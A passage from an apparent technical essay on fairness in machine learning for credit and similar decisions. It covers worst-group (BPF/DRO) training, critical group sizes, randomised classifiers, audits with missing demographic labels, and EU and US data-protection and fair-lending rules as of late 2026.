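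Even wide bounds can show whether a ratio falls below a threshold. Under US employment guidance, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. On the Adult data, every ratio consistent with the two partial datasets was below 0.8, so an auditor could have flagged possible discrimination without seeing anyone's complete record. The two assumptions that produce a single estimate were almost exact on COMPAS, but on Adult they missed the true ratio by 0.05 and 0.16.

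The method also has a practical limit, because it checks a grid of possible combinations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A real credit model has far more than two inputs.

### Choosing a method when labels are incomplete

Audits often compare several training methods and recommend one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested how much missing group labels change that recommendation. The audits covered four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, with groups defined by race, sex and the two combined. Each audit compared ordinary training with four alternatives, and Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels from the training methods.

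Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. As a baseline, Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, which changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. The reruns also drew partly different data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that a single audit's recommendation can easily change even when no labels are missing.

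Without group labels, the candidate methods that relied on them produced the same classifier as ordinary training, and the audit's rule chose between the identical models alphabetically. A reader who saw only how often the recommendations changed would mistake the effect of these alphabetical choices for a finding about fairness.

These results are somewhat encouraging for an institution that has labels for some of its applicants. But Tomar hid labels only from training and always used the complete set to measure results and choose between methods, which an institution without all the labels cannot do. The experiments therefore do not show how often an auditor would pick the wrong method if they also had to measure disparities with incomplete labels.

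### What the law allows in late 2026

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The prohibition also covers data about health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so a lender needs no such exception to record them. A lender probably does need one to guess ethnic origin from surnames, since the prohibition covers data that reveal it.

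The AI Act now supplies a legal basis for work on bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, added an Article 4a to the Act. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring, process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
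- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

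The earlier provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI, but does not oblige them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but for credit scoring and similar uses that duty does not start until 2 December 2027. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

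The first condition would seem to rule out using sensitive data to correct a bias if a blind method could correct it just as well. It would be much harder to argue that a blind method can detect a bias against an ethnic group. The fourth condition, read literally, prevents a lender that relies on Article 4a from giving its applicants' ethnic data to an outside auditor. A trusted third party would probably have to collect the data itself, on its own legal basis.

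In the United States, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Age is not on this list. There are several exceptions. Mortgage lenders must request such information for monitoring, and many lenders to small businesses must collect the race, ethnicity and sex of the principal owners. The CFPB (2026) has issued a revised small-business rule that requires compliance from 1 January 2028.

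Any lender may also ask applicants about group membership to test its own compliance with the law. It must tell them that they need not answer and, where this applies, that it will record certain information based on their appearance or surname if they decline. The rule thus allows proxies, but it governs what a lender may collect. Another section of Regulation B governs how the lender may use that information, so permission to run a self-test does not settle whether the lender may train its credit model on the answers.

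American lenders now have less reason to run such tests. A final rule from the CFPB (2026), effective since 21 July, changed the provisions on disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule also affects special credit programmes for underserved groups, one of the few settings in which a lender could both collect and use group membership. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group opposed to the rule, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

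The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association challenged it in a suit filed on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### The case for staying blind

Supporters of blind methods can answer that sensitive records, such as those of people's ethnicity, are dangerous to hold because an institution can leak or misuse them. Europe's data protection authorities share some of this concern. In January 2026 they advised legislators to allow the use of sensitive data for bias correction only when strictly necessary, within clear limits and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

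The privacy argument is much stronger against labelling everyone than against labelling a sample. A lender could train its model with a blind method, then survey 1,000 volunteers about their race and have an outside body hold the answers. That would be enough to reveal a large gap between large groups without recording every applicant's race.

A second reply is that a proxy can harm the people it puts in the wrong group. The 80% proxy counts a fifth of Red applicants as Blue. When everyone's forms look alike, this does them no extra harm, since all applicants get the same prediction, but it can when the forms are more informative. If Red applicants with typically Blue surnames also share other features, minimax training on the proxy labels gives no priority to improving the predictions for them, and an audit that uses the same proxy will count their losses as Blue's. BPF does not sort people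 by surname, so it cannot make this particular mistake.

The third reply is that a list of named groups leaves out groups nobody thought of. Tomar's audits offer some evidence on a mild version of this problem, in which the list contains race and sex but not their combinations. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, the gap between combinations of race and sex also widened or accuracy fell for the worst-off combination. Two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed met the same criteria 55.0% of the time, so most of the 69.9% is noise.

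Nearly all the excess came from one method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates. It showed the pattern in 94.2% of cases. However, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination, so it made predictions worse for everyone rather than sacrificing a hidden minority. When Tomar kept only cases where the method stayed within one point of ordinary accuracy, the rate fell to 61.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

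This only weakly supports the worry about overlooked groups, at least when those groups are combinations of recorded attributes. An auditor with data on race and sex can also check every combination of the two that is large enough to measure. No one can run that check for an unrecorded attribute, such as a speaker's accent, but BPF's guarantee covers any group defined by such an attribute if the group reaches the minimum size.

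## How small a group can be protected

BPF can protect the speakers of an unrecorded accent only if there are enough of them. A designer cannot solve this by lowering the minimum group size ρ indefinitely, because below a certain value BPF returns the uniform classifier.

### The critical size

Martinez and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and the Brier score, this happens at or below a critical size of

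ρ* = |Y| × E[ min over y of p(y|X) ],

where |Y| is the number of labels and p(y|X) is the true probability of label y given the features. The proof has three steps.

1. The uniform classifier has the same loss whichever label is true, so every group has the same risk under it: ln|Y| in cross-entropy and 1 − 1/|Y| in Brier score. The learner can always fall back on this classifier, so the minimax risk is never higher.
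2. Suppose the adversary can assemble a group in which all labels are equally common among people with the same features, whatever those features are. The features then reveal nothing about the label within the group, and no classifier can serve it better than the uniform one. The minimax risk is therefore no lower either.
3. The remaining question is how large such a group can be. Among people with features x, the adversary can take everyone with the rarest label and equally many people with each other label, which comes to a share of |Y| × min p(y|x). Averaging over all features gives ρ*. For a smaller ρ, the adversary takes only part of this group.

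In the population where all cases have the same features and 20% have label 1, the group consists of all cases with label 1 and an equal number with label 0, so ρ* is 0.4. The table compares Brier risks under ordinary training and BPF.

| Minimum size ρ | BPF's probability of label 1 | Risk of worst group of size ρ, ordinary training | Risk of worst group of size ρ, BPF | Average risk, BPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
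| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With two labels, the critical size is twice the lowest achievable error rate. The best decision for any person is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min p(y|x), the probability of the other label. With more labels, the critical size and the lowest error rate are less closely related. If everyone has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels, the lowest error rate is 40% but the critical size is only 0.3. The predictions for the two most likely labels become equal at a much larger group size, ρ = 0.7.

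The collapse also affects people whose features are informative. In the earlier example with one informative question, 60% of applicants answer yes and repay 90% of the time, while the other 40% repay 60% of the time. The lowest error rate is 22%, so the critical size is 0.44. At any smaller ρ, the lender predicts a repayment probability of 0.5 even for those who answer yes.

The proof assumes that every label is possible for every person. An early version of the paper, by Martinez and colleagues, revises the formula for cases where this fails, counting only the labels possible for each person. The revision is mistaken because it gives full weight to people whose label is certain. Suppose half of a lender's applicants always repay, and 80% of the other half do. The revised formula gives a critical size of 0.7, which implies that at ρ = 0.5 the lender should assign everyone in the second half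 a repayment probability of 0.5. The worst half would then have a risk of 0.50, but assigning 0.8 instead would reduce it to 0.32. The original formula gives 0.2, which is correct here, although the applicants who always repay keep their accurate prediction.

### What is left of the guarantee

In Martinez and colleagues' experiments on the Adult income data, the worst group's cross-entropy reached that of the uniform classifier when the minimum group size was about 30% of the data. Black people make up 9.6% of that dataset, and the other two racial minorities they list make up 2.9% and 1.8%, so all three are far below the size at which the guarantee becomes meaningful.

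Error rates suggest that the Adult dataset is not unusual. *Alpha and Prejudice*, by Li and colleagues, reports the accuracy of minimax classifiers trained with group labels and the share of the data in the smallest of four groups defined by race and sex. Doubling a classifier's error rate gives a rough estimate of the critical size, which would be lower if a better classifier exists.

| Dataset | Error rate | Estimated critical size | Smallest of the four groups | Error rate needed to protect a group of that size |
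|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.7% | 29% | 4.8% | below 2.4% |
| Law school | 11.7% | 23% | 2.7% | below 1.4% |
| COMPAS | 33.6% | 67% | 9.5% | below 4.7% |

The estimate for Adult agrees with the collapse that Martinez and colleagues observed. The estimate for COMPAS exceeds one half, the largest group size for which BPF's two-group problem has a solution, so in theory BPF could only return the uniform classifier on COMPAS. However, Li and colleagues ran BPF at the sizes of these smallest groups and saw no collapse. A later section examines this conflict.

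Below the critical size, the guarantee remains true but is worthless, because it ensures only that no group will have a higher risk than if the lender ignored every application form. Protection for every "sufficiently large" group therefore covers few minorities in the usual sense, unless the outcome is highly predictable. Even Red applicants, a third of the total in the original lender example, fall below the critical size of 0.4. With ρ set to one third, BPF lowers Red's risk from 0.56 to 0.50 and raises Blue's from 0.20 to 0.50.

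Any method that made the same promise would face this limit, because whatever classifier the lender chooses, some group of the critical size will have a risk at least as high as the uniform classifier's. The groups that cause the collapse are artificial, however, since the adversary picks their members according to whether they repaid. That gives a designer a good reason to protect fewer groups, as the rule-based methods do, or to name the groups. A lender that knows who is Red can use minimax training to bring Red's risk to 0.48 and leave Blue's at 0.36.

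### Better features and weighted losses

Better features lower the critical size only if they lower the error rate. The informative question above improves the predicted probabilities considerably but doesn't lower the error rate. Without it, 22% of applicants default and the lender's best decision is to approve everyone. With it, repayment is still the more likely outcome whichever answer an applicant gives, so the lender again approves everyone and the critical size for BPF remains 0.44.

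A feature helps when it reverses some decisions. Suppose the original lender finds a question that picks out a tenth of its applicants, of whom 80% default. The lender now refuses them and approves the rest, of whom about 13% default. The error rate falls from 20% to 14%, and the critical size from 0.4 to 0.28.

The designer can also change the loss. Martinez and colleagues note that weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss for each label by a chosen weight and suits problems where one outcome is preferable, may have a different critical size and a different critical classifier. The three-step argument shows how. The classifier must have the same loss for every label, so the learner falls back on unequal probabilities. The adversary needs a group in which that classifier is the best possible. If π_y is the share of label y in this group, the critical size is

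E[ min over y of p(y|X)/π_y ].

With equal weights, each π_y is 1/|Y| and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the population with 20% label 1, doubling the weight of label 1 raises the critical size from 0.40 to 0.45. At or below 0.45, everyone receives a probability of 0.62 for label 1. Doubling the weight of label 0 instead of label 1 lowers the critical size from 0.40 to 0.36.

Because no π_y can exceed 1, the critical size cannot fall below E[min p(y|X)], which is the error rate when there are two labels. Reweighting can therefore at most halve the critical size. On Adult, that would lower it from about 0.3 to no less than 0.15, which is still well above the share of Black people in the dataset.

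### The price of blindness

A designer who does know the groups might still wonder how much BPF would cost compared with minimax training on those groups. Martinez and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let ρ be the share of the smallest named group, R* the minimax risk that BPF achieves at that size, and R̂ the minimax risk with the groups known. Then

(risk of the worst-off named group under BPF) − R̂ ≤ R* − (lowest possible average risk).

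The proof uses only two facts. First, every named group has a share of at least ρ, so its risk under BPF is at most R*. Second, R̂ is the highest of several group risks, so it is at least their average, which is at least the average risk under ordinary training.

Suppose the population with 20% label 1 is divided into two named groups of equal size, each with 20% label 1. Because the groups are alike, minimax training with group labels gives the same result as ordinary training, a Brier risk of 0.32 for both groups. BPF with ρ = 0.5 predicts 0.4 and gives both groups a risk of 0.40, an increase of 0.08. The bound on this increase is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16.

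The extra risk from not knowing the groups depends on how closely they resemble the partition that BPF optimizes for. If label 1 made up 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the worse-off group would have a risk of 0.44 under BPF and 0.42 with known groups, a difference of 0.02. If one group contained all the cases with label 1, making up 40% of that group, the difference would be zero. The bound is 0.16 in all three cases because it uses only the overall population. The extra risk is largest when there is no disparity between the groups to correct.

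The bound shrinks as ρ grows and never exceeds the gap between the uniform classifier and ordinary training, which is 0.18 in this example. But it covers only the worst-off named group. In the lender example with ρ set to one third, Red's risk is 0.50 under BPF and would be 0.48 with known groups, a difference of just 0.02. Blue's risk is 0.14 higher than it would be with known groups, and the bound does not include that increase.

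### Small groups in finite data

The critical size depends on how predictable the outcome is, so collecting records from more people does not change it. A second limit on group size depends on the amount of data. Each fully weighted case counts 1/ρ times as much in the worst group's risk as in the overall average, which is twice as much at ρ = 0.5 and 20 times at ρ = 0.05, so a few unusual cases can change the result.

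Khani and colleagues show that the error in estimating the gap between one group's risk and the average is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√( log(1/δ) / (nρ) ),

where n is the number of cases, ρ the group's share and δ the chance that the bound fails. Going from a group of half the population to one of 5% makes this bound about three times as wide. A designer with ten times as much data could restore it.

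Small groups are hard to protect even when they are named. Diana and colleagues bound the difference between training and test error for their minimax method, and the bound depends mainly on the size of the smallest group's sample. A dataset of 10,000 people contains only 100 members of a 1% group, whether or not it records who they are. BPF avoids this problem below its critical size, at least in theory, because its solution there is the uniform classifier, whose risk is the same in every sample.

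Auditors face the same limit when they look for bias in a finished classifier. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size and overall refusal rate, how many of a group's members a classifier must refuse before a statistical test can conclude that it disadvantages them. Under a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, if a lender refuses half of all applicants, a group of four can never provide enough evidence, because all four would be refused by chance about 6% of the time, but five refusals out of five would be enough. If the lender refuses 80% of applicants, the group needs at least 14 members.

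Khani and colleagues prove that, when all groups count equally, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap over groups of every size. They suggest multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population raised to a power k, instead of setting a minimum group size. If the largest weighted gap is M, a group with share a has a gap of at most M/aᵏ.

*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a similar reason for weighting groups by size in clustering, where an algorithm sorts people into clusters without using labels. If two clusters are the same size, a subgroup of one person has the largest possible imbalance because one person cannot be in both.

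Weighting avoids treating a group of 9.9% quite differently from one of 10%, but protection weakens as groups get smaller. The same is true of the earlier bound based on the spread of losses. A smaller k protects small groups better but requires much more data. In Khani and colleagues' analysis, halving the estimation error takes 16 times as many cases at k = 1, 64 times as many at k = ½ and 1,024 times as many at k = ¼.

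### Choosing the minimum size

The simplest way to choose ρ is to set it by policy. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of requiring good performance for every group that makes up at least 20% of the data. Such thresholds have some precedent in law. Under American hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers were expected to check at least once a year for adverse impact on each racial, ethnic or sex group of at least 2%. A lender that set ρ at 2% would need an error rate below 1% to avoid the uniform classifier.

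Another way to set the minimum group size, ρ, is to use the share of a known group. Li, Namkoong and Xia do this for a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They want the model to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, and the smallest such group makes up 5% of the data. This figure is reasonable for their purpose because they evaluate a finished model and let the user decide which attributes may define a group. BPF's groups can also depend on the label, so the same ρ is far more demanding there.

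In the example with the informative question, the worst 5% under the best classifier are people who answered no, with a Brier risk of 0.48, if only the answer can define a group. If the label can also define a group, the worst 5% are people who answered yes and then defaulted, with a risk of 1.62. An institution should not reuse a value of ρ chosen for one kind of group with the other.

If nobody has recorded who belongs to the group, the coin-flip survey described earlier can estimate its share. Li and colleagues point out that the survey satisfies differential privacy, a formal standard, with a parameter of ln 3. This means members and non-members differ by at most a factor of three in how likely they are to give each answer.

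Privacy makes the estimate less precise, especially for small groups. The estimate is calculated by doubling the share of "female" answers and then subtracting one half, so any sampling error in that share doubles too. The coin flips also add noise. With 1,000 participants, the margin of error around an estimate of 2% is more than 5 percentage points, so the survey could not distinguish a group of 2% from one of 6%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 30,000 participants, compared with about 750 if people answered a direct question truthfully.

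A policymaker can also start from an acceptable risk and find the smallest group size at which the worst group's risk is still acceptable. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this size a certificate of robustness. If a Brier risk of 0.50 is acceptable in the population with 20% label 1, the classifier from ordinary training has a certificate of 0.57, and the BPF classifier for ρ = 0.5 has a certificate of 0.44. When the certificate is above 0.5, a group that makes up most of the population can have an unacceptable risk.

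In the search for ρ that Martinez and colleagues suggest, the policymaker has to weigh the worst group's risk against everyone else's. If the only requirement were a worst-group risk of at most 0.50, the uniform classifier would meet it for groups of every size. If the policymaker also required an average risk of at most 0.36, the search would stop at a ρ of about 0.59. The search shows how much protecting the worst group raises everyone else's risk before anyone commits to a group size. It may also show that no acceptable trade-off protects the groups the policymaker had in mind.

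### The cost of a wrong choice

On the Adult data, Martinez and colleagues trained BPF classifiers for a range of minimum group sizes and tested each at other sizes. How well a classifier served the worst-served group depended on how closely the training and test group sizes matched. Training for a smaller group size always made results worse for the best-served group, at every size tested.

The population in which 20% of people have label 1 shows the same pattern. Suppose the designer should have chosen ρ = 0.5. The table gives the Brier risks of the worst half and the other half for several values of ρ.

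| ρ used in training | Risk of the worst half | Risk of the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 or less | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Setting ρ to 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the worst half's risk by only 0.01 and lowers the other half's by 0.10. Setting it to 0.4 harms both halves. A small change in the prediction barely affects the worst half, because a prediction of 0.4 is best for that half, but the other half's risk changes steadily as the prediction moves. In this example, a designer who is unsure which ρ to choose should err towards a larger one.

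The argument for a larger ρ is weaker if the group that matters is much smaller than ρ. Such a group still has some protection, because its members also belong to larger groups that BPF covers. If groups of size ρ have a risk of at most R*, a group with a smaller share a of the population has a risk of at most (ρ/a) × R*. A group a tenth of the minimum size can therefore have up to ten times the permitted risk.

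The smallest group is not always the right one to plan for. Li and colleagues set ρ to the share of the smallest group in each dataset, but found that on Adult a different group had the lowest accuracy. A designer who knew that a larger group was worst served could choose a larger ρ and give up less accuracy for everyone else.

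## Whether worst-case training changes a classifier's decisions

A lender usually has to turn each predicted probability into a decision to approve or refuse, and different probabilities can lead to the same decision. In the population where everyone has the same features and 20% have label 1, ordinary training gives label 1 a probability of 0.2, and BPF with ρ = 0.5 gives it 0.4. A lender who picks the more likely label will predict 0 for everyone in both cases. Several papers prove that this kind of agreement holds more generally.

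### Why worst-case and average error rank classifiers alike

A deterministic classifier always gives the same decision for the same input, so under zero-one loss each case has a loss of exactly 0 or 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, use this fact to calculate the worst-fraction error. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a share e of the population. The adversary fills its group of size ρ with wrong cases first. If e is at least ρ, everyone in the group has a wrong decision. If e is smaller, all the wrong cases fit into the group and make up e/ρ of it. Therefore

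worst-fraction error = min(1, e/ρ).

Worst-fraction error never falls when the average error e rises, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-fraction error. If the lowest available error rate is below ρ, minimizing either measure selects the same classifiers. Otherwise, every classifier has a worst-fraction error of 1, so the measure cannot be used to choose between them.

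In the population where 20% of labels are 1, always predicting 0 gives a worst-fraction error of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at ρ = 0.5, and always predicting 1 gives an error of 1. Zhai and colleagues assume that each input has only one true label, but the calculation also holds without this assumption, for example when a lender's identical applicants have different outcomes.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for DRO with a family of limits that includes the chi-squared ball. As long as the worst-case error is below 1, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower average error. For the chi-squared ball that covers groups that make up half the population, the worst-case error is e + √(e(1 − e)), where e is the average error and is at most 0.5. An average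 error of 10% gives a worst-case error of 40%, and 20% gives 60%. A designer who chooses a model's settings by worst-case error will therefore choose the ones with the lowest average error.

These results require all mistakes to count equally. Suppose approving a defaulter costs the lender 3 and refusing a reliable applicant costs 1. If 20% of applicants default, approving everyone costs 0.6 per applicant on average and refusing everyone costs 0.8. For the worst half of applicants, however, approving everyone costs 1.2 on average and refusing everyone costs 1. Approving everyone therefore has the lower overall average cost, but refusing everyone has the lower worst-half cost, even though both classifiers are deterministic.

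Even when the rankings agree, a worst-case guarantee can require more data. In the formula above, an average error of 1% becomes a worst-case error of 11%. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) shows that if some available classifier makes no mistakes, halving the tolerated worst-case error under a chi-squared limit takes about four times as many training cases, while halving the tolerated average error takes about twice as many. It also shows that if every available classifier makes some mistakes, halving the tolerated excess error takes about four times as many cases for either measure.

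### Training on cross-entropy or the Brier score

Zero-one loss is difficult to optimise, so designers train on a surrogate such as cross-entropy. With a fully flexible model, this leaves the decisions unchanged. If label 0 is more likely for people with certain features, the classifier will favour label 1 for them only if the adversary gives the cases with label 1 more weight. But when the classifier favours label 1, those cases have the lower loss, so an adversary that maximises loss will not give them more weight. BPF can therefore assign the two labels equal probability, as it does at or below the critical size, but it cannot make the classifier favour the less likely label.

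Hu and colleagues prove a general result for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with smooth divergences and a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. If the model is fully flexible and the true distribution is known, at least one DRO solution makes the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest possible error rate.

The result is weaker for real models, which can represent only some decision rules. Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training could also produce a solution found by DRO if it used a steeper loss, which rises faster for badly predicted cases. They conclude that DRO still optimizes for the best decisions on the original population but becomes more sensitive to outliers. However, a steeper loss can change a limited model's decisions, so the theorem does not rule out that DRO and ordinary training with the original loss lead to different decisions.

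In their experiments with linear models, the decisions did change, mostly for the worse. DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training on all eight datasets. The table shows results for four of them, and includes a structured version of DRO whose adversary must give the same weight to everyone in a named category, which here means everyone with the same label. "Shifted error" is the error rate after the mix of labels changes as unfavourably as the limit allows.

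| Dataset | Error, ordinary training | Error, DRO | Error, structured DRO | Shifted error, ordinary training | Shifted error, DRO | Shifted error, structured DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

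Structured DRO greatly reduced error under distribution shift on Adult and Blood, but reduced it only slightly on MNIST and not at all on Satimage. The equivalence does not apply to structured DRO because its adversary cannot single out individual misclassified examples.

### Why a named group can still gain

Two classifiers with similar average errors can distribute their mistakes very differently. In the earlier lending example, classifier B has a higher average error than classifier A (25% against 18%) but nearly halves the error rate for Red.

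A named group can therefore gain despite the equivalence, but judging a blind method by its worst-fraction error gives no reason to choose the classifier that helps the group. At ρ = 1/3, the worst-fraction error is 54% for A and 75% for B, so A is better by this measure. A lender that knows who is Red can see that B has the lower maximum group error.

### Drawing decisions at random

A randomised classifier draws its decision from stated probabilities, so a person's expected zero-one loss can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five deterministic models, each correct for 90% of people, in which at least four of the five are correct for every person. Each model used alone is wrong about everyone in its worst tenth. If the lender instead picks one of the five at random for each decision, nobody has more than a 20% chance of a wrong decision. The worst-fraction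 error at ρ = 0.1 falls from 1 to 0.2, and average accuracy stays at 90%.

Randomising among the five models in this example beats using any one of them, but a deterministic majority vote would do better. At least four models are right about every case, so the vote would always be right.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher worst-fraction error than a deterministic one with the same average error, e. No case can count for more than 1/ρ times its normal weight, so the worst-fraction error cannot exceed e/ρ.

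Boosted CVaR classification trains a series of models. After training each one, it gives the cases that model got wrong about 2.7 times their previous weight, then trains the next. It then uses validation data to find the mixture of these models with the lowest worst-fraction error at the chosen ρ. A designer who changes ρ only has to repeat this last step.

If the weighted error in every round is at most g, an equal mixture of T models gives each of the n training cases an error probability of at most

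g + √( ln n / (2T) ).

With 50,000 cases, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes more than 500 models. Zhai and colleagues trained 50 or 100 and tested the method on COMPAS and three image datasets. At small ρ, the method's worst-fraction error was much lower than ordinary training's. At large ρ, the method put nearly all the weight on the first model, which came from ordinary training.

Randomisation has less to offer when the outcome itself is uncertain. The table shows error rates in the population with 20% label 1.

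| How the decision is made | Average error | Error of the worst half | Error of the worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Draw from ordinary training's probability of 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Draw from BPF's probability of 0.4 (ρ = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Flip a coin (BPF for ρ of 0.4 or less) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At ρ = 0.5, always predicting 0 is best. At ρ = 0.3, a coin flip lowers the worst-group error from 0.67 to 0.50 but raises the average error from 0.20 to 0.50. The best choice changes at the critical size, ρ = 0.4. With two labels and a fully flexible model, every population has a critical size. Above it, the adversary can form a group in which the usual decisions are still the best ones, so randomisation cannot help. Below it, the adversary can use the evenly balanced group described earlier, on which no classifier can do better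 than a coin flip. The large gains in the experiments must therefore come mainly from avoiding mistakes that were avoidable with some of the available models.

This affects how to read the published results for BPF, because Martinez and colleagues calculate error rates for decisions drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. A lower risk for the worst-off does not imply fewer wrong decisions about them. In the table, BPF with ρ = 0.5 lowers the worst half's Brier risk from 0.56 to 0.48, but its error rate in that half is higher than that of ordinary training with either random or fixed decisions.

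On Adult with ρ = 0.15, Martinez and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.3% for White people, apparently calculated in the same way. Always predicting the lower income would be right for about 75% of them. Choosing the more likely label under the same BPF probabilities could give a much lower error rate.

### Lotteries in lending and medicine

Random decisions give everyone the same chance of a mistake, but only some people will get a wrong decision. If a lender flips a coin for everyone, about half of its decisions will be wrong. The worst-off 30% will then all have wrong decisions, compared with two thirds of the worst-off 30% under the fixed rule. Whether the coin flip is fairer depends on whether people are owed an equal chance beforehand or a good outcome afterwards.

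Zhai and colleagues point out that credit applicants could apply repeatedly until the lender approves them. If each attempt has a 50% chance of approval, an applicant who tries five times has a 97% chance of at least one approval. The lender could prevent this by keeping the result of each applicant's first draw.

A more basic objection is that a randomised classifier may give identical applicants different decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges this but defends randomisation where people can game the system. A fixed rule strict enough to deter gaming may reject qualified people, often those least able to game it, while a randomised rule gives everyone less reason to game it. The lender can also publish the probabilities rather than keep them secret. These arguments support some randomisation in lending, but not the particular probabilities that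 BPF produces.

Randomisation can also lower the error rate of a classifier that must meet a fairness requirement. In an example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only deterministic classifiers that approve both groups at the same rate are one that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone. Both have an error rate of 1/2. A randomised classifier meets the same requirement with an error rate of 3/8.

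A deterministic classifier's decisions can also be arbitrary, because they can depend on randomness in training that isn't visible in the final model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares 100 models produced by the same learning process for predicting reoffending. All 100 agree about one person but split over another, whose prediction therefore depends on which model an institution deploys.

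Random decisions are easiest to defend in such evenly balanced cases, and much harder to defend in medicine when the evidence clearly favours one choice. If 20% of patients with the same symptoms have an illness, flipping a coin would leave half of the ill patients untreated and treat half of the healthy ones. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that some settings may require a deterministic classifier, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate or fair. Its simplest remedy is to choose the label with the highest score. For BPF, this makes the decisions equivalent to ordinary ones again whenever the model is flexible enough.

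### When the probabilities themselves matter

Supporters of worst-case training can reply that many institutions use the probabilities directly. A lender may set interest rates by the risk of default, and a hospital may give doctors a patient's estimated risk of death and leave the decision to them. In such cases, a wrong prediction is worse when it is made with high confidence, but zero-one loss counts all wrong predictions equally.

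A change in predicted probabilities can also change decisions if the threshold is not 0.5. Suppose the original lender approves applicants whose probability of repayment is at least 0.7. Ordinary training gives everyone 0.8, so the lender approves them all. BPF with ρ = 0.5 gives everyone 0.6, so the lender refuses them all, although 80% would repay. If the lender used the same prediction to set interest rates, it would charge for a 40% default rate when the true rate is 20%.

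The reply is therefore right that worst-case training can change decisions, but the change may not help anyone. BPF's probabilities are a compromise between groups, so an institution should not treat them as forecasts of how often something will happen. The reply's argument is stronger for regression, where the prediction is a number and the zero-one equivalence does not apply. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that VFair narrowed gaps in regression but rarely in classification.

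### Networks that fit all their training data

Reweighting can fail for a different reason in large neural networks. If a network predicts every training case almost perfectly, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the adversary has no high-loss group to upweight.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this with DRO over named groups. One task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), with four groups defined by sex and hair colour. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

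| Training | Average, ordinary | Average, DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DRO |
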